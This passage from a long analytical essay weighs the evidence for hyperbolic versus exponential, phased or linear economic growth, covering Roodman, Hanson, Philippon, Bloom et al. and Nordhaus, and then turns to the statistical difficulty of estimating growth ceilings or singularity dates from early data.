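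The model does worse with other series. For population, the median singularity date is 2175, presumably because of the fall in fertility. B rises to 1.70 for world output per person and is 0.95 for output per person in France, which Roodman used to represent the most productive economies. In both cases the median simulated history becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. Roodman had expected the model to fit the per-person series less well, because income per person depends on separate changes in output and population.

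### The last two centuries

For each observation, Roodman also fitted the model to only the earlier data and compared the observation with simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the outcomes simulated from data through 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the preceding fast growth. The four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulated outcomes.

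If the model were right, high and low results would come in no particular order. Three high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was more than ordinary variation around a smooth curve, and the later run of low results suggests that the acceleration has since weakened. With B at 0.55, the growth rate in the model rises by about 46% every time output doubles. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no clear acceleration.

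Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than it looks. Standard growth models produce it by assuming that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When he let output feed back into every input, steady growth almost never occurred. Growth rates either kept rising or fell until the inputs wore out faster than output replaced them. When he also let production use up natural resources, one simulation began to explode and then collapsed to zero. These simulations show that steady growth needs an explanation, but they can't show that it is about to end, and the direct evidence on productivity is more relevant to that question.

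### How reliable the historical series are

Roodman estimated world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. Maddison estimated income for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates, and Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

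Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. Von Foerster and colleagues tried to remove such duplicates. Their formula gives only 95 million people in year 1, and its typical error is 7%, so the estimate they used for that time must have been well below Kremer's 170 million.

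Researchers who built a population database for climate modelling put the uncertainty in their estimates at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman used these ranges to give the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones, and to scale early output up or down in two rows of his table. The scaling moves all the early estimates in the same direction, so it doesn't test what happens if one estimate is too high and the next too low, which would change the growth rate between them much more.

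The evidence is even thinner before 10,000 BCE. Kremer and Roodman both relied on three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with newer ones, but Roodman found that one of the replacements, half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, didn't match the population density and area given for it, which would give nearly 10 million.

Estimates of income before 1820 can also be based on modern patterns. De Long, an economist, noticed that richer populations grew faster between the early 19th century and the Second World War, and used that relationship to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. He also quadrupled the growth in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejected both steps. Switching to De Long's series moved the singularity date by only nine years, but both series use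 much the same population figures.

### One curve or several phases

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether the record supports hyperbolic growth. He argued that the ancient estimates were too unreliable to show a steady acceleration, and that the result depended heavily on the industrial era. He thought Kremer's regressions showed only that the growth rate had increased, which could also happen through a few separate phases of growth.

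B depends heavily on the industrial era, as a rough calculation ending in 1800 shows. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 900 million in 1800, population grew by about 0.037% a year before year 1 and 0.093% a year after it. The typical population was 15 times as large in the later period, so B is ln(2.5)/ln(15), or about 0.33. This is positive, but far below the 1.22 from the two points that included 1960. It also changes a lot with the estimate for year 1. Raising that estimate by 75% reduces B to 0.13, and cutting it by 75% raises B to 0.73.

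Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, as Kremer's simplest model implies, when the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive B produces a singularity. This is a good answer to evidence that B is less than 1, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the ancient data. B values of 0.13 and 0.73 are both positive, but at the same growth rate the lower value puts the singularity more than five times as far in the future.

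Roodman also thought Garfinkel had been too dismissive of Kremer's regression. If growth had jumped once, a smooth curve should miss the data in long runs, first on one side and then on the other. Kremer had checked his errors for such runs, and formal tests for structural breaks check for the same kind of pattern. But Roodman found such runs in his own results for the 19th century and for recent decades. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be over.

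Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already proposed an account based on phases, modelling world output as the sum of several parts that each grow exponentially at a constant rate. If industry starts at 1% of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while farming makes up the rest and doubles every 860 years, industry reaches half of the economy after about a century. The growth rate of total output rises from about 0.13% to 2.4% a year, although neither part's growth rate has changed. A plot of the total's growth rate against the level of output would appear to show a positive B.

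Hanson fitted two versions to 54 observations going back 2 million years. The first is a sum of four exponential terms. The second has three terms, but the change from one to the next can be sharper or more gradual than in a simple sum.

| Phase | Doubling time, four terms | Largest term from | Doubling time, three terms | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
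| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The four-term version had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But each exponential term has a size and a growth rate, so the sum has eight adjustable numbers, while the hyperbola has three. Hanson could not find a clear historical meaning for the term with a 58-year doubling time. It seems mainly to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough.

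Hanson preferred the three-term version, which fits slightly better with the same number of adjustable numbers. In this version the change from hunting to farming was sharp, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour, while industry took over slowly. Under this model, the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, with growth still speeding up. By Roodman's figures, world output took about 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson used De Long's series, which includes extra growth to account for better goods, but making the same adjustment to Roodman's figures would shorten the doubling time only to about 16 years. Like the hyperbolic models, Hanson's preferred model has overestimated recent growth.

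The two accounts differ most clearly about the farming era. In Hanson's four-term model, output doubled about 7.5 times in that era at a roughly constant growth rate. On a hyperbolic curve with B = 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 17-fold over the same increase in output. A rise that large should be visible even in poor data, but wars, plagues and changes in climate also moved growth over centuries. The largest errors in Hanson's fit were swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Garfinkel thought that early growth was probably too irregular to fit either a hyperbola or a few clean exponentials.

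Growth could speed up again even if it has come in separate phases. Hanson suggested that a new phase might become possible only once the economy reached a certain size, or that a larger economy might have more chances to discover one. In either case, size would feed back into growth through occasional jumps. If the next jump resembles earlier ones, his preferred model implies that the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is based on just three past transitions, including one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting populations.

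## Productivity series and direct estimates of feedback

World output rises when there are more people and machines, even if technology stands still. Economists who want to know whether technology feeds on itself therefore look at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. The usual starting point is

output = A·capital^c·labour^(1−c)

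where A is TFP and c is about 0.3. The growth rate of TFP is then

growth of A = growth of output − c·(growth of capital) − (1 − c)·(growth of labour)

If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, TFP grows by 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1%.

The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes TFP as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. But TFP is estimated indirectly, as a residual, the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Better technology raises it, but so do factories running closer to capacity and, if the labour figure counts only hours, better-educated workers. Any error in the output or capital figures also ends up in the residual.

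### Constant percentages or constant amounts

Growth models since the 1950s have mostly assumed that TFP grows exponentially. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) compared this with linear growth, in which TFP rises by the same amount each year. B is 0 for exponential growth and −1 for linear growth, where the constant yearly increase makes the growth rate inversely proportional to the level of TFP.

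American TFP since the Second World War looks linear, rising each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. After 41 years TFP has doubled, so the same yearly addition is a growth rate of only 1.2%. Linear growth would therefore account for the slowdown in American productivity growth that has long puzzled economists.

Philippon fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. Both fit the earlier period about equally well, but the straight line's forecast was close and the exponential curve's was far too high. He then repeated the test for 23 countries, most of them in Western Europe, from 1890 to 2019, using trends that adjusted gradually as each year's figure was added. The table gives the typical (root mean square) forecast error as a percentage of each country's average TFP.

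| Sample | Forecast horizon | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 years | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 years | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The linear model had the smaller error in all 23 countries. It also fitted Taiwan, where TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, enough that an exponential curve should have been easy to recognise. But some economies slowed even relative to a linear trend. In the euro area, the yearly addition to TFP fell by more than half after 1990, and in Japan it fell further.

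Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, used Bayesian methods to compare the exponential and linear models. They gave the exponential model an initial weight of 90% and updated the weights according to how well each model had forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The weights hardly changed until the 1970s, but by 2022, when the data end, nearly all the weight was on the linear model. The data from 1909 to 1949 that the economist Robert Solow used in his pioneering study of TFP could not have distinguished the two models, because TFP began rising faster around 1930 and a line with a single increase in slope looks much like a curve.

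Jones and colleagues' country results are nearly as one-sided as Philippon's. Greece is the only exception in their table of forecast errors, although they name Ireland in the text. China is ambiguous, with a break around 1980 and some acceleration between 2000 and 2010. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they confine the main claim to the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive".

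### How far the linear result reaches

A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a post on the forum LessWrong, which argued that the linear model succeeded on recent data more because of the random shocks it assumed than because of its trend, and that exponential growth did better over longer periods. The point about shocks has some merit, because yearly changes in American TFP varied about as much after the Second World War as before it in absolute terms, but only about a third as much in percentage terms. A model whose shocks have a constant absolute size will therefore fit better, whatever its trend.

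The objection has less force when the models are judged on simple forecasts of the level of TFP, because the assumed size of the shocks isn't scored. Jones and colleagues found that the linear model also did better on this measure, with a mean squared error less than half the exponential model's. It kept its advantage when they let the size of the shocks change over time. They accept, though, that they could not reject a gentler upward curve than the exponential one, so B might lie between −1 and 0.

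B also depends on how technology enters the production function. Many growth models multiply labour, rather than output, by technology. Technology measured this way equals A^(1/(1−c)), or about A^1.43. If A grows linearly, the growth rate of this measure is proportional to its level to the power −0.7, so the same data give a B of −0.7. The treatment of education matters too, since Philippon found that TFP was close to linear when it included the gains from better schooling, but that its absolute increases shrank over time after he removed those gains.

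The criticism about longer periods is partly right, because a single straight line can't describe several centuries. The American trend reaches zero in 1831 if it is extended backwards from 1890. Philippon found one structural break in American TFP, around 1930, after which the yearly addition more than tripled. For earlier centuries he used British income per person and found breaks around 1650 and 1830. He had no figures for hours worked before 1890, so part of the break around 1650 may reflect people working more.

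The yearly addition to TFP, as a share of its level at the time, was 0.35% after the 1650 break, 0.82% after 1830 and 3.26% after 1930. The growth rate therefore rose from one era to the next but fell within each. Philippon suggests a mixed model in which TFP grows linearly most of the time, but each year has a 0.5 to 1% chance of starting a new regime, with a yearly addition proportional to the level of TFP already reached. Feedback in this model occurs through rare jumps, much as in Hanson's account of world output. Three jumps are again too few to establish how their size depends on the level.

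### The idea production function

A TFP series cannot show why growth slowed, because it contains no information about how hard people were trying to improve technology. Economists add that information with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people do research at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how the growth rate from a given research effort changes as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling A halves that growth rate. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier.

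Feedback enters when better technology pays for more research. Suppose that research effort rises in proportion to technology, so that R = k·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = α·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with

B = λ − β

Technology therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If the number of researchers is fixed, there is no feedback through research effort, and B is −β.

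Technology can grow steadily even when β is positive, provided something else keeps research effort rising. If effort grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λ·n/β, where rising effort offsets rising difficulty. A series can therefore look perfectly exponential even when β is large.

### Measuring research effort

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by this effort.

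The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This is a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, but sustaining it in 2014 took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year. The paper also reports declines in research productivity for crop yields and new medicines.

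In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while TFP growth weakened. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year.

We can calculate β from these declines if λ is 1. Research productivity then equals α·A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. This is about 0.2 for chips (6.8/35) and about 3.1 for the whole economy (5.1/1.65), where TFP grew by about 1.65% a year.

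If research effort rose in proportion to technology, B = λ − β would be about 0.8 for chips and −2.1 for the economy. Setting λ to three quarters lowers the aggregate β to about 2.4, but B is still about −1.7. Research effort on chips actually grew far more slowly than the number of transistors, so the formula's condition did not hold, and the positive value for chips doesn't mean that Moore's law was about to explode.

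Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected in 2021 that the conclusion about chips depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold over the period while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added over 50,000 times as many transistors a year at the end as at the start. Philippon concludes that Moore's law is probably better than linear and worse than exponential.

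The equation is consistent with both descriptions. Multiplying it by A gives the absolute yearly improvement, α·A^(1−β)·R^λ. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains but larger absolute gains as technology advances. When β is above 1, both shrink. The estimate of β for the whole economy is well above 1, so research productivity falls whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute amounts.

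This also clears up an apparent conflict with the linear model. Jones and colleagues read their results as implying a β of about 1, since constant research effort would then produce constant yearly additions to TFP. But effort was not constant. If 23 times as many researchers produced additions of roughly the same size, either β is much higher than 1, or λ is close to zero and extra researchers hardly matter. Jones and colleagues accept that linear growth doesn't solve the research productivity puzzle.

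A deeper problem is that TFP does not count ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* argues that growth has become harder to achieve, but discovery has not. If companies make as many discoveries per researcher as before but each discovery raises measured output less, a β calculated from TFP will be too high as a description of research. It would still describe the feedback that matters for economic growth, because only discoveries that raise output can fund more research.

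### Faster than exponential progress in computing

Computing has the strongest record of acceleration. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales, in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), examined long series of performance in storing, transmitting and processing information, some dating back to the 19th century. The trends curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, which means the percentage rate of improvement had risen over the long run.

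Such a curve can come from separate exponential trends, like Hanson's curve for world output, and need not be hyperbolic. Here, a change of technology separates the trends. In a 2007 history of computing costs, the economist William Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

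Performance series also don't include research effort. Spending on computing research grew enormously over the same century, and under the idea production function that growth alone can raise the rate of improvement, even when each further improvement is harder to make. A study could separate the two effects by combining these series with yearly research spending, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips.

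### How output can accelerate while research gets harder

Roodman argues that the aggregate β of about 3 is compatible with the positive B he estimated for world output, though the two seem to conflict, because technology is only one of the things that grow. If better technology also brings more capital and more people, research effort can rise faster than the difficulty of research.

To see how, let e be the combined exponent of all the inputs that do not grow with output. The other inputs, with a combined exponent of 1 − e, grow in proportion to it. Then output is proportional to A·output^(1−e), which means that A is proportional to output^e and output grows 1/e times as fast as technology. If a fixed share of output goes to research, the idea production function gives

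growth rate of output ∝ output^(λ − e·β)

The feedback exponent for output is therefore λ − e·β. The table shows its value for λ = 1 and β = 3.1, with illustrative exponents for labour and land.

| Inputs that grow with output | Exponent of the fixed inputs (e) | B for output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −2.1 |
| Capital | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Capital and population, with land fixed | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In every row, research productivity falls equally steeply as technology improves. Output still accelerates in the last row because each improvement in technology supports many more people and machines, and so many more researchers. This result is sensitive to the exponent for land, and B is almost exactly zero if that exponent is one third instead of 0.2. The β in the table comes from US data since the 1930s, and nobody has measured it for the farming era.

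The last row resembles the world before about 1900. The middle row is closer to rich countries today, where capital grows with output but the number of workers doesn't. Acceleration could return if another input that grows with output replaced human labor.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs of such a replacement in American data, in work he first circulated in 2015 and published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. In his model, the replacement is information capital (computers, software and similar assets), which improves rapidly while labour stays scarce.

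The model's results depend on how easily information capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is above 1 if firms respond to a 1% fall in the price of information capital relative to labour by using over 1% more of it relative to labour. In that case, information capital's share of costs grows as it gets cheaper, until it makes up nearly all of them, and growth keeps rising because the economy can produce more information capital. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks and growth ends up depending on labour, the scarce input.

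Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, information capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. The rate of technical improvement is constant, so the acceleration does not depend on feedback from research. Wages also grow ever faster, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Nordhaus derived one test from consumer spending and six from production. The table summarises his 2015 results, for which most of the data end between 2012 and 2014.

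| What should happen before a singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods that become cheaper | On the whole, such goods took a slightly smaller share from 1929 to 2012 | Fail |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Pass |
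| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly decline slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Fail |
| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | It fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Pass |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Fail |

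The two passes were weak. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point when economic growth exceeds 20% a year, which happens in his simulation when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the pace it has risen since 2000, capital's share would not reach that level until about 2100. He could not establish that information technology had caused the rise, and some of it may reflect housing or errors in the figures. Computers and other information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of total capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

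The failures are informative about the period he studied, but less so about later decades. In his own simulation, growth looks ordinary for a long time before it explodes, so an observer should see steady productivity growth early on whether or not a singularity is coming. The tests based on shares of income or spending are more useful as early signs. They also avoid most of the problems of measuring prices, because they don't require estimating how much better this year's computers are than last year's.

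Measurement error matters more for the productivity test than Nordhaus allowed. He considered whether official figures understate productivity growth in the information technology that consumers buy, which was about 2.5% of the economy. He wrote that an understatement of 10% a year would make total productivity growth too low by 0.025% a year. But 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%, which is ten times his figure and about a fifth of average TFP growth. This possible error is too large to dismiss as he did, even though he regarded 10% as an upper limit and correcting a constant understatement would raise growth without making it accelerate.

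### What has changed since

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows a set of indicators based on the 2021 article. They overlap with the earlier tests but also include how easily capital can substitute for labour, the condition on which the model depends. The lab has set rules in advance for how strongly each reading counts as evidence of a takeoff, which makes it harder to single out whichever indicator is rising. It cautions that positive readings would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming.

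The most encouraging recent productivity figure for anyone expecting acceleration is the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. A single year is weak evidence of a trend, and the productivity boom of the 1990s faded. The figure also measures output per worker rather than TFP. Output per worker rises when companies install more equipment, so a year of heavy investment in data centres can raise it without any improvement in TFP.

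A rising capital share of income was one of the two tests that Nordhaus's data passed, but the share has not clearly risen further since. He counted all income that did not go to workers as capital's, including taxes on sales and imports. American customs duties have surged recently, and including them would make labour's share look smaller even if companies kept none of the money. After excluding such taxes, Haver Analytics found no decline in labour's share more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

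## How much early data reveal about a ceiling or a singularity

A short series often looks exponential whatever is driving the growth, because a distant ceiling slows it only slightly at first and weak feedback speeds it up only slightly. The growth equation can be used to calculate how long each effect can go undetected.

### Four series that start alike

Suppose four quantities start at level 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounding continuously. One is exponential and one is logistic with a ceiling of 100. The other two are hyperbolic, one with B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, and one with much weaker feedback, B = 0.1.

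| Series | Year 5 | Year 15 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.65 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Logistic, K = 100 | 1.65 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.1 | 1.67 | 5.1 | 35 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 1.79 | 24 | infinite since year 18 |

By year 5, the series with strong feedback is 9% above the exponential series, the one with weak feedback is 1.3% above it, and the logistic series is less than 0.2% below it. By year 15, the series with strong feedback is five times as large as the exponential series, but the logistic series is still only 2% below it, even though the logistic series will never pass 100 and the exponential series will pass it in year 46.

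These comparisons make the curves look easier to tell apart than they are, because they treat the initial growth rate as known to be exactly 10%. An analyst who has to estimate the rate from the same data can fit an exponential curve with a slightly different rate and starting level, which removes much of the difference. The next table gives the largest percentage gap between each series and its closest exponential curve.

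| Series | First 5 years | First 10 years | First 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, K = 100 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 1.2% | 7% | 39% |

If the analyst measures each series once a year with random errors of about 5%, ten years of data are usually enough to recognise the strong feedback, but five are not. The weak feedback and the ceiling still cannot be recognised after 15 years. Historical estimates of world population often have errors much larger than 5%.

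### How a ceiling and feedback can cancel

The logistic growth rate is s·(1 − y/K), so a ceiling of K reduces the growth rate at level y by the fraction y/K, compared with the rate s if there were no ceiling. At level 4.4 with a ceiling of 100, the reduction is 4.4%, which takes the growth rate from 10.1% to 9.7% a year. With a ceiling of 10, the reduction at the same level would be 44%. An analyst who can detect only reductions of at least one fifth will therefore miss any ceiling more than five times the current level.

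When a series has both feedback and a ceiling, its growth rate is s·y^B·(1 − y/K). Taking logarithms gives

ln(growth rate) = ln s + B·ln y + ln(1 − y/K)

Differentiating with respect to ln y gives the slope of the growth rate against the level on logarithmic scales:

slope = B − y/(K − y)

For a purely hyperbolic curve the slope is B. The ceiling subtracts y/(K − y), the level reached so far divided by the distance still to go. The growth rate keeps rising as long as the slope is positive, and it peaks when the slope is zero, at

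y = K·B/(1 + B)

With B = 0.55, the growth rate peaks when the series reaches about 35% of its ceiling. If the growth rate is still rising, the ceiling must be at least 2.8 times the current level, but it could be barely higher than that. If the example's series with B = 0.55 had a ceiling of 100, its growth rate would climb from 10% to about 46% a year and start to fall at level 35, after which the series would less than triple. An analyst who extrapolated the acceleration just before the peak would badly overestimate later growth.

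Continued acceleration rules out more distant ceilings when feedback is weaker. With B = 0.1, the growth rate peaks when the level reaches only 9% of the ceiling, so continued acceleration would mean that the ceiling is at least 11 times the current level. But such weak acceleration is hard to detect.

The formula also shows why a steady growth rate is ambiguous. The slope is zero for an exponential curve with no ceiling, and also for a curve with B = 0.1 that has reached 9% of its ceiling. An estimate of B that ignores the ceiling will be too low well before growth slows. For example, if the true B is 0.55, the slope is 0.44 at a tenth of the ceiling and 0.30 at a fifth. Observations over a wide range of levels can separate the two effects, because B adds the same amount to the slope at every level, while the ceiling subtracts more as the level rises.

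### Why the ceiling and the speed are hard to estimate together

A slower logistic curve with a higher ceiling can pass through nearly the same points as a faster curve with a lower one. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows this with simulated data on coral regrowth, using parameter values from earlier field estimates. The coral initially covers 0.72% of the area, and its cover grows logistically at a rate of 0.91 per year towards a ceiling of about 80%. With 30 measurements divided between two dates, 2.74 and 6.84 years after the start, the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide.

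By the second date the coral already covers 66% of the area, more than four fifths of the ceiling, but a curve with a speed of 0.85 and a ceiling of 90% also reaches 66% at that date. At the earlier date this second curve is at 6.9% instead of 8.0%, a difference of about one percentage point, which is smaller than the typical error of 2.3 points in an individual simulated measurement. At 10.95 years the two curves are ten points apart, so moving some of the measurements to that date greatly reduced the uncertainty without increasing the number of measurements.

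A profile likelihood shows how far this trade-off extends. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data given those values. To profile the ceiling, K, an analyst fixes it at many values in turn and, for each one, adjusts the other parameters to find the highest possible likelihood. The usual 95% range consists of every K for which the logarithm of this likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum across all K.

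If the profile likelihood for the ceiling, K, has a sharp peak, the data determine the ceiling well. If it rises and then stays level as K increases, the data give a lower limit for the ceiling but no upper limit. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) used profile likelihoods to test a logistic model of tumour growth on 22 simulated observations from the first five days, and concluded that such early data could not identify the ceiling. While the tumour is small, the logistic solution is effectively exponential and hardly depends on K.

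A rough version of the same calculation for the logistic series with a ceiling of 100 assumes yearly measurements from year 0 to year 15, with errors of 5%. The 95% range would typically include every ceiling above about 11, as well as growth with no ceiling. The series is at 4.4 in year 15, so the data would rule out only ceilings below about two and a half times that level.

Estimates of a singularity date have the same problem. The time remaining is 1/(B × current growth rate), so if the data are consistent with values of B close to zero, they are also consistent with dates arbitrarily far away. For the series with B = 0.1, where the true singularity is 85 years after the last observation, the same measurements would give a range from roughly two decades after that observation to never.

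Researchers who study financial bubbles have worked on this problem for longer, because they want to know when a bubble will end. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, used a seven-parameter model in which the price accelerates towards a critical time while oscillating faster and faster. Earlier least-squares estimates of the critical time had been quite unstable. They profiled the critical time and adjusted the likelihood for uncertainty in the other six parameters, since a plain profile likelihood often gives biased estimates. This produced a range of dates instead of a single one. Sometimes the profile had several peaks, which they treated as separate scenarios and compared by their likelihoods.

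Even a correctly calculated range is reliable only if the model is right. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) tested forecasts of the date when accelerating activity should culminate. The errors were larger for real earthquake sequences than for synthetic ones, especially close to the eruption, when a forecast would matter most.

The range of allowed parameter values can also determine the answer before the fitting starts. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) compares several models of early epidemic growth, including one in which new cases are proportional to cumulative cases raised to a power between 0 and 1, so B in the growth equation lies between −1 and 0. A fit with these limits cannot produce hyperbolic growth, and if growth is accelerating, the closest possible result is exponential growth.

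### Estimated ceilings tend to be too low

Marketing researchers noticed that ceilings estimated from early data tend to be too low, which makes the wide range of possible ceilings a bigger problem. In studies using the Bass model, the estimated number of eventual buyers was often close to the number who had already bought by the last observation. As researchers added later observations, the estimated ceiling rose and the estimated strength of imitation fell.

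Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model repeatedly to data on twelve innovations, extending the data each time. On average, a 10% increase in observed adoption went with a 5% increase in the estimated ceiling, a 10% decrease in the coefficient of imitation and a 15% increase in the coefficient of spontaneous adoption. If these proportions held as adoption doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%.

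Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from a Bass model with a fixed ceiling, to test whether the estimates had drifted only because the real ceilings were rising, as they did for hybrid corn. The simulated estimates drifted by similar amounts. In conditions like those of typical marketing studies, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high, even though the model was correct. The bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of observations and how far adoption still was from the ceiling.

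They attributed the bias to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters, so adding parameters doesn't help. They tried more flexible models on six of the innovations, in case the Bass model had missed something, and the estimates changed even more as data were added.

A wrong model can bias the estimated ceiling in either direction. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found opposite patterns of drift depending on the skew of the true adoption curve. Even with noiseless data, a logistic curve fitted to Gompertz data gives a ceiling that rises with every added observation, while a Gompertz curve fitted to logistic data gives one that keeps falling. A rising estimate can thus mean that the real ceiling is rising, that the fitted curve has the wrong shape, or that the earlier data were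 too noisy.

The standard errors reported with a fit can understate the uncertainty in its estimates. In *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, Boswijk and Franses (2005) found in simulations that two standard ways of fitting the Bass model made the estimates look much more precise than they were. Their own version treated the random variation differently and forecast better on 12 series of compact disc adoption.

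### The half-curve rule

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 simulated series to find out how much of an S-curve an analyst needs to see. They varied the size of the errors and the part of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated how far off the estimates could be. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the estimate with 90% confidence.

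This rule is useful for a technology well on its way to saturation, but it helps little with a series that has barely slowed. The logistic series with a ceiling of 100 takes about 45 years to reach 50, growing 50-fold, and until then the rule gives no assurance about the ceiling.

Applying the rule is also circular, because the analyst needs to know the ceiling to know what share of the curve the data cover. Using the fitted ceiling makes the data look more complete than they are. If a series has reached 40% of its true ceiling and the estimate is 20% too low, it will appear to have reached 50%. Since all the simulated series were logistic, the rule also doesn't protect against fitting an S-curve to growth that won't level off.

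Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives a confidence of 95% rather than 90% for roughly the same conditions, and warns that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling as low as the data allow. To counter this, he describes trying several weightings of the data and keeping the one that gives the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he points out was within the expected margin of error. That is a fair defence of a single forecast, but the error was in the direction of the known bias, and his correction depends on the forecaster's judgement.

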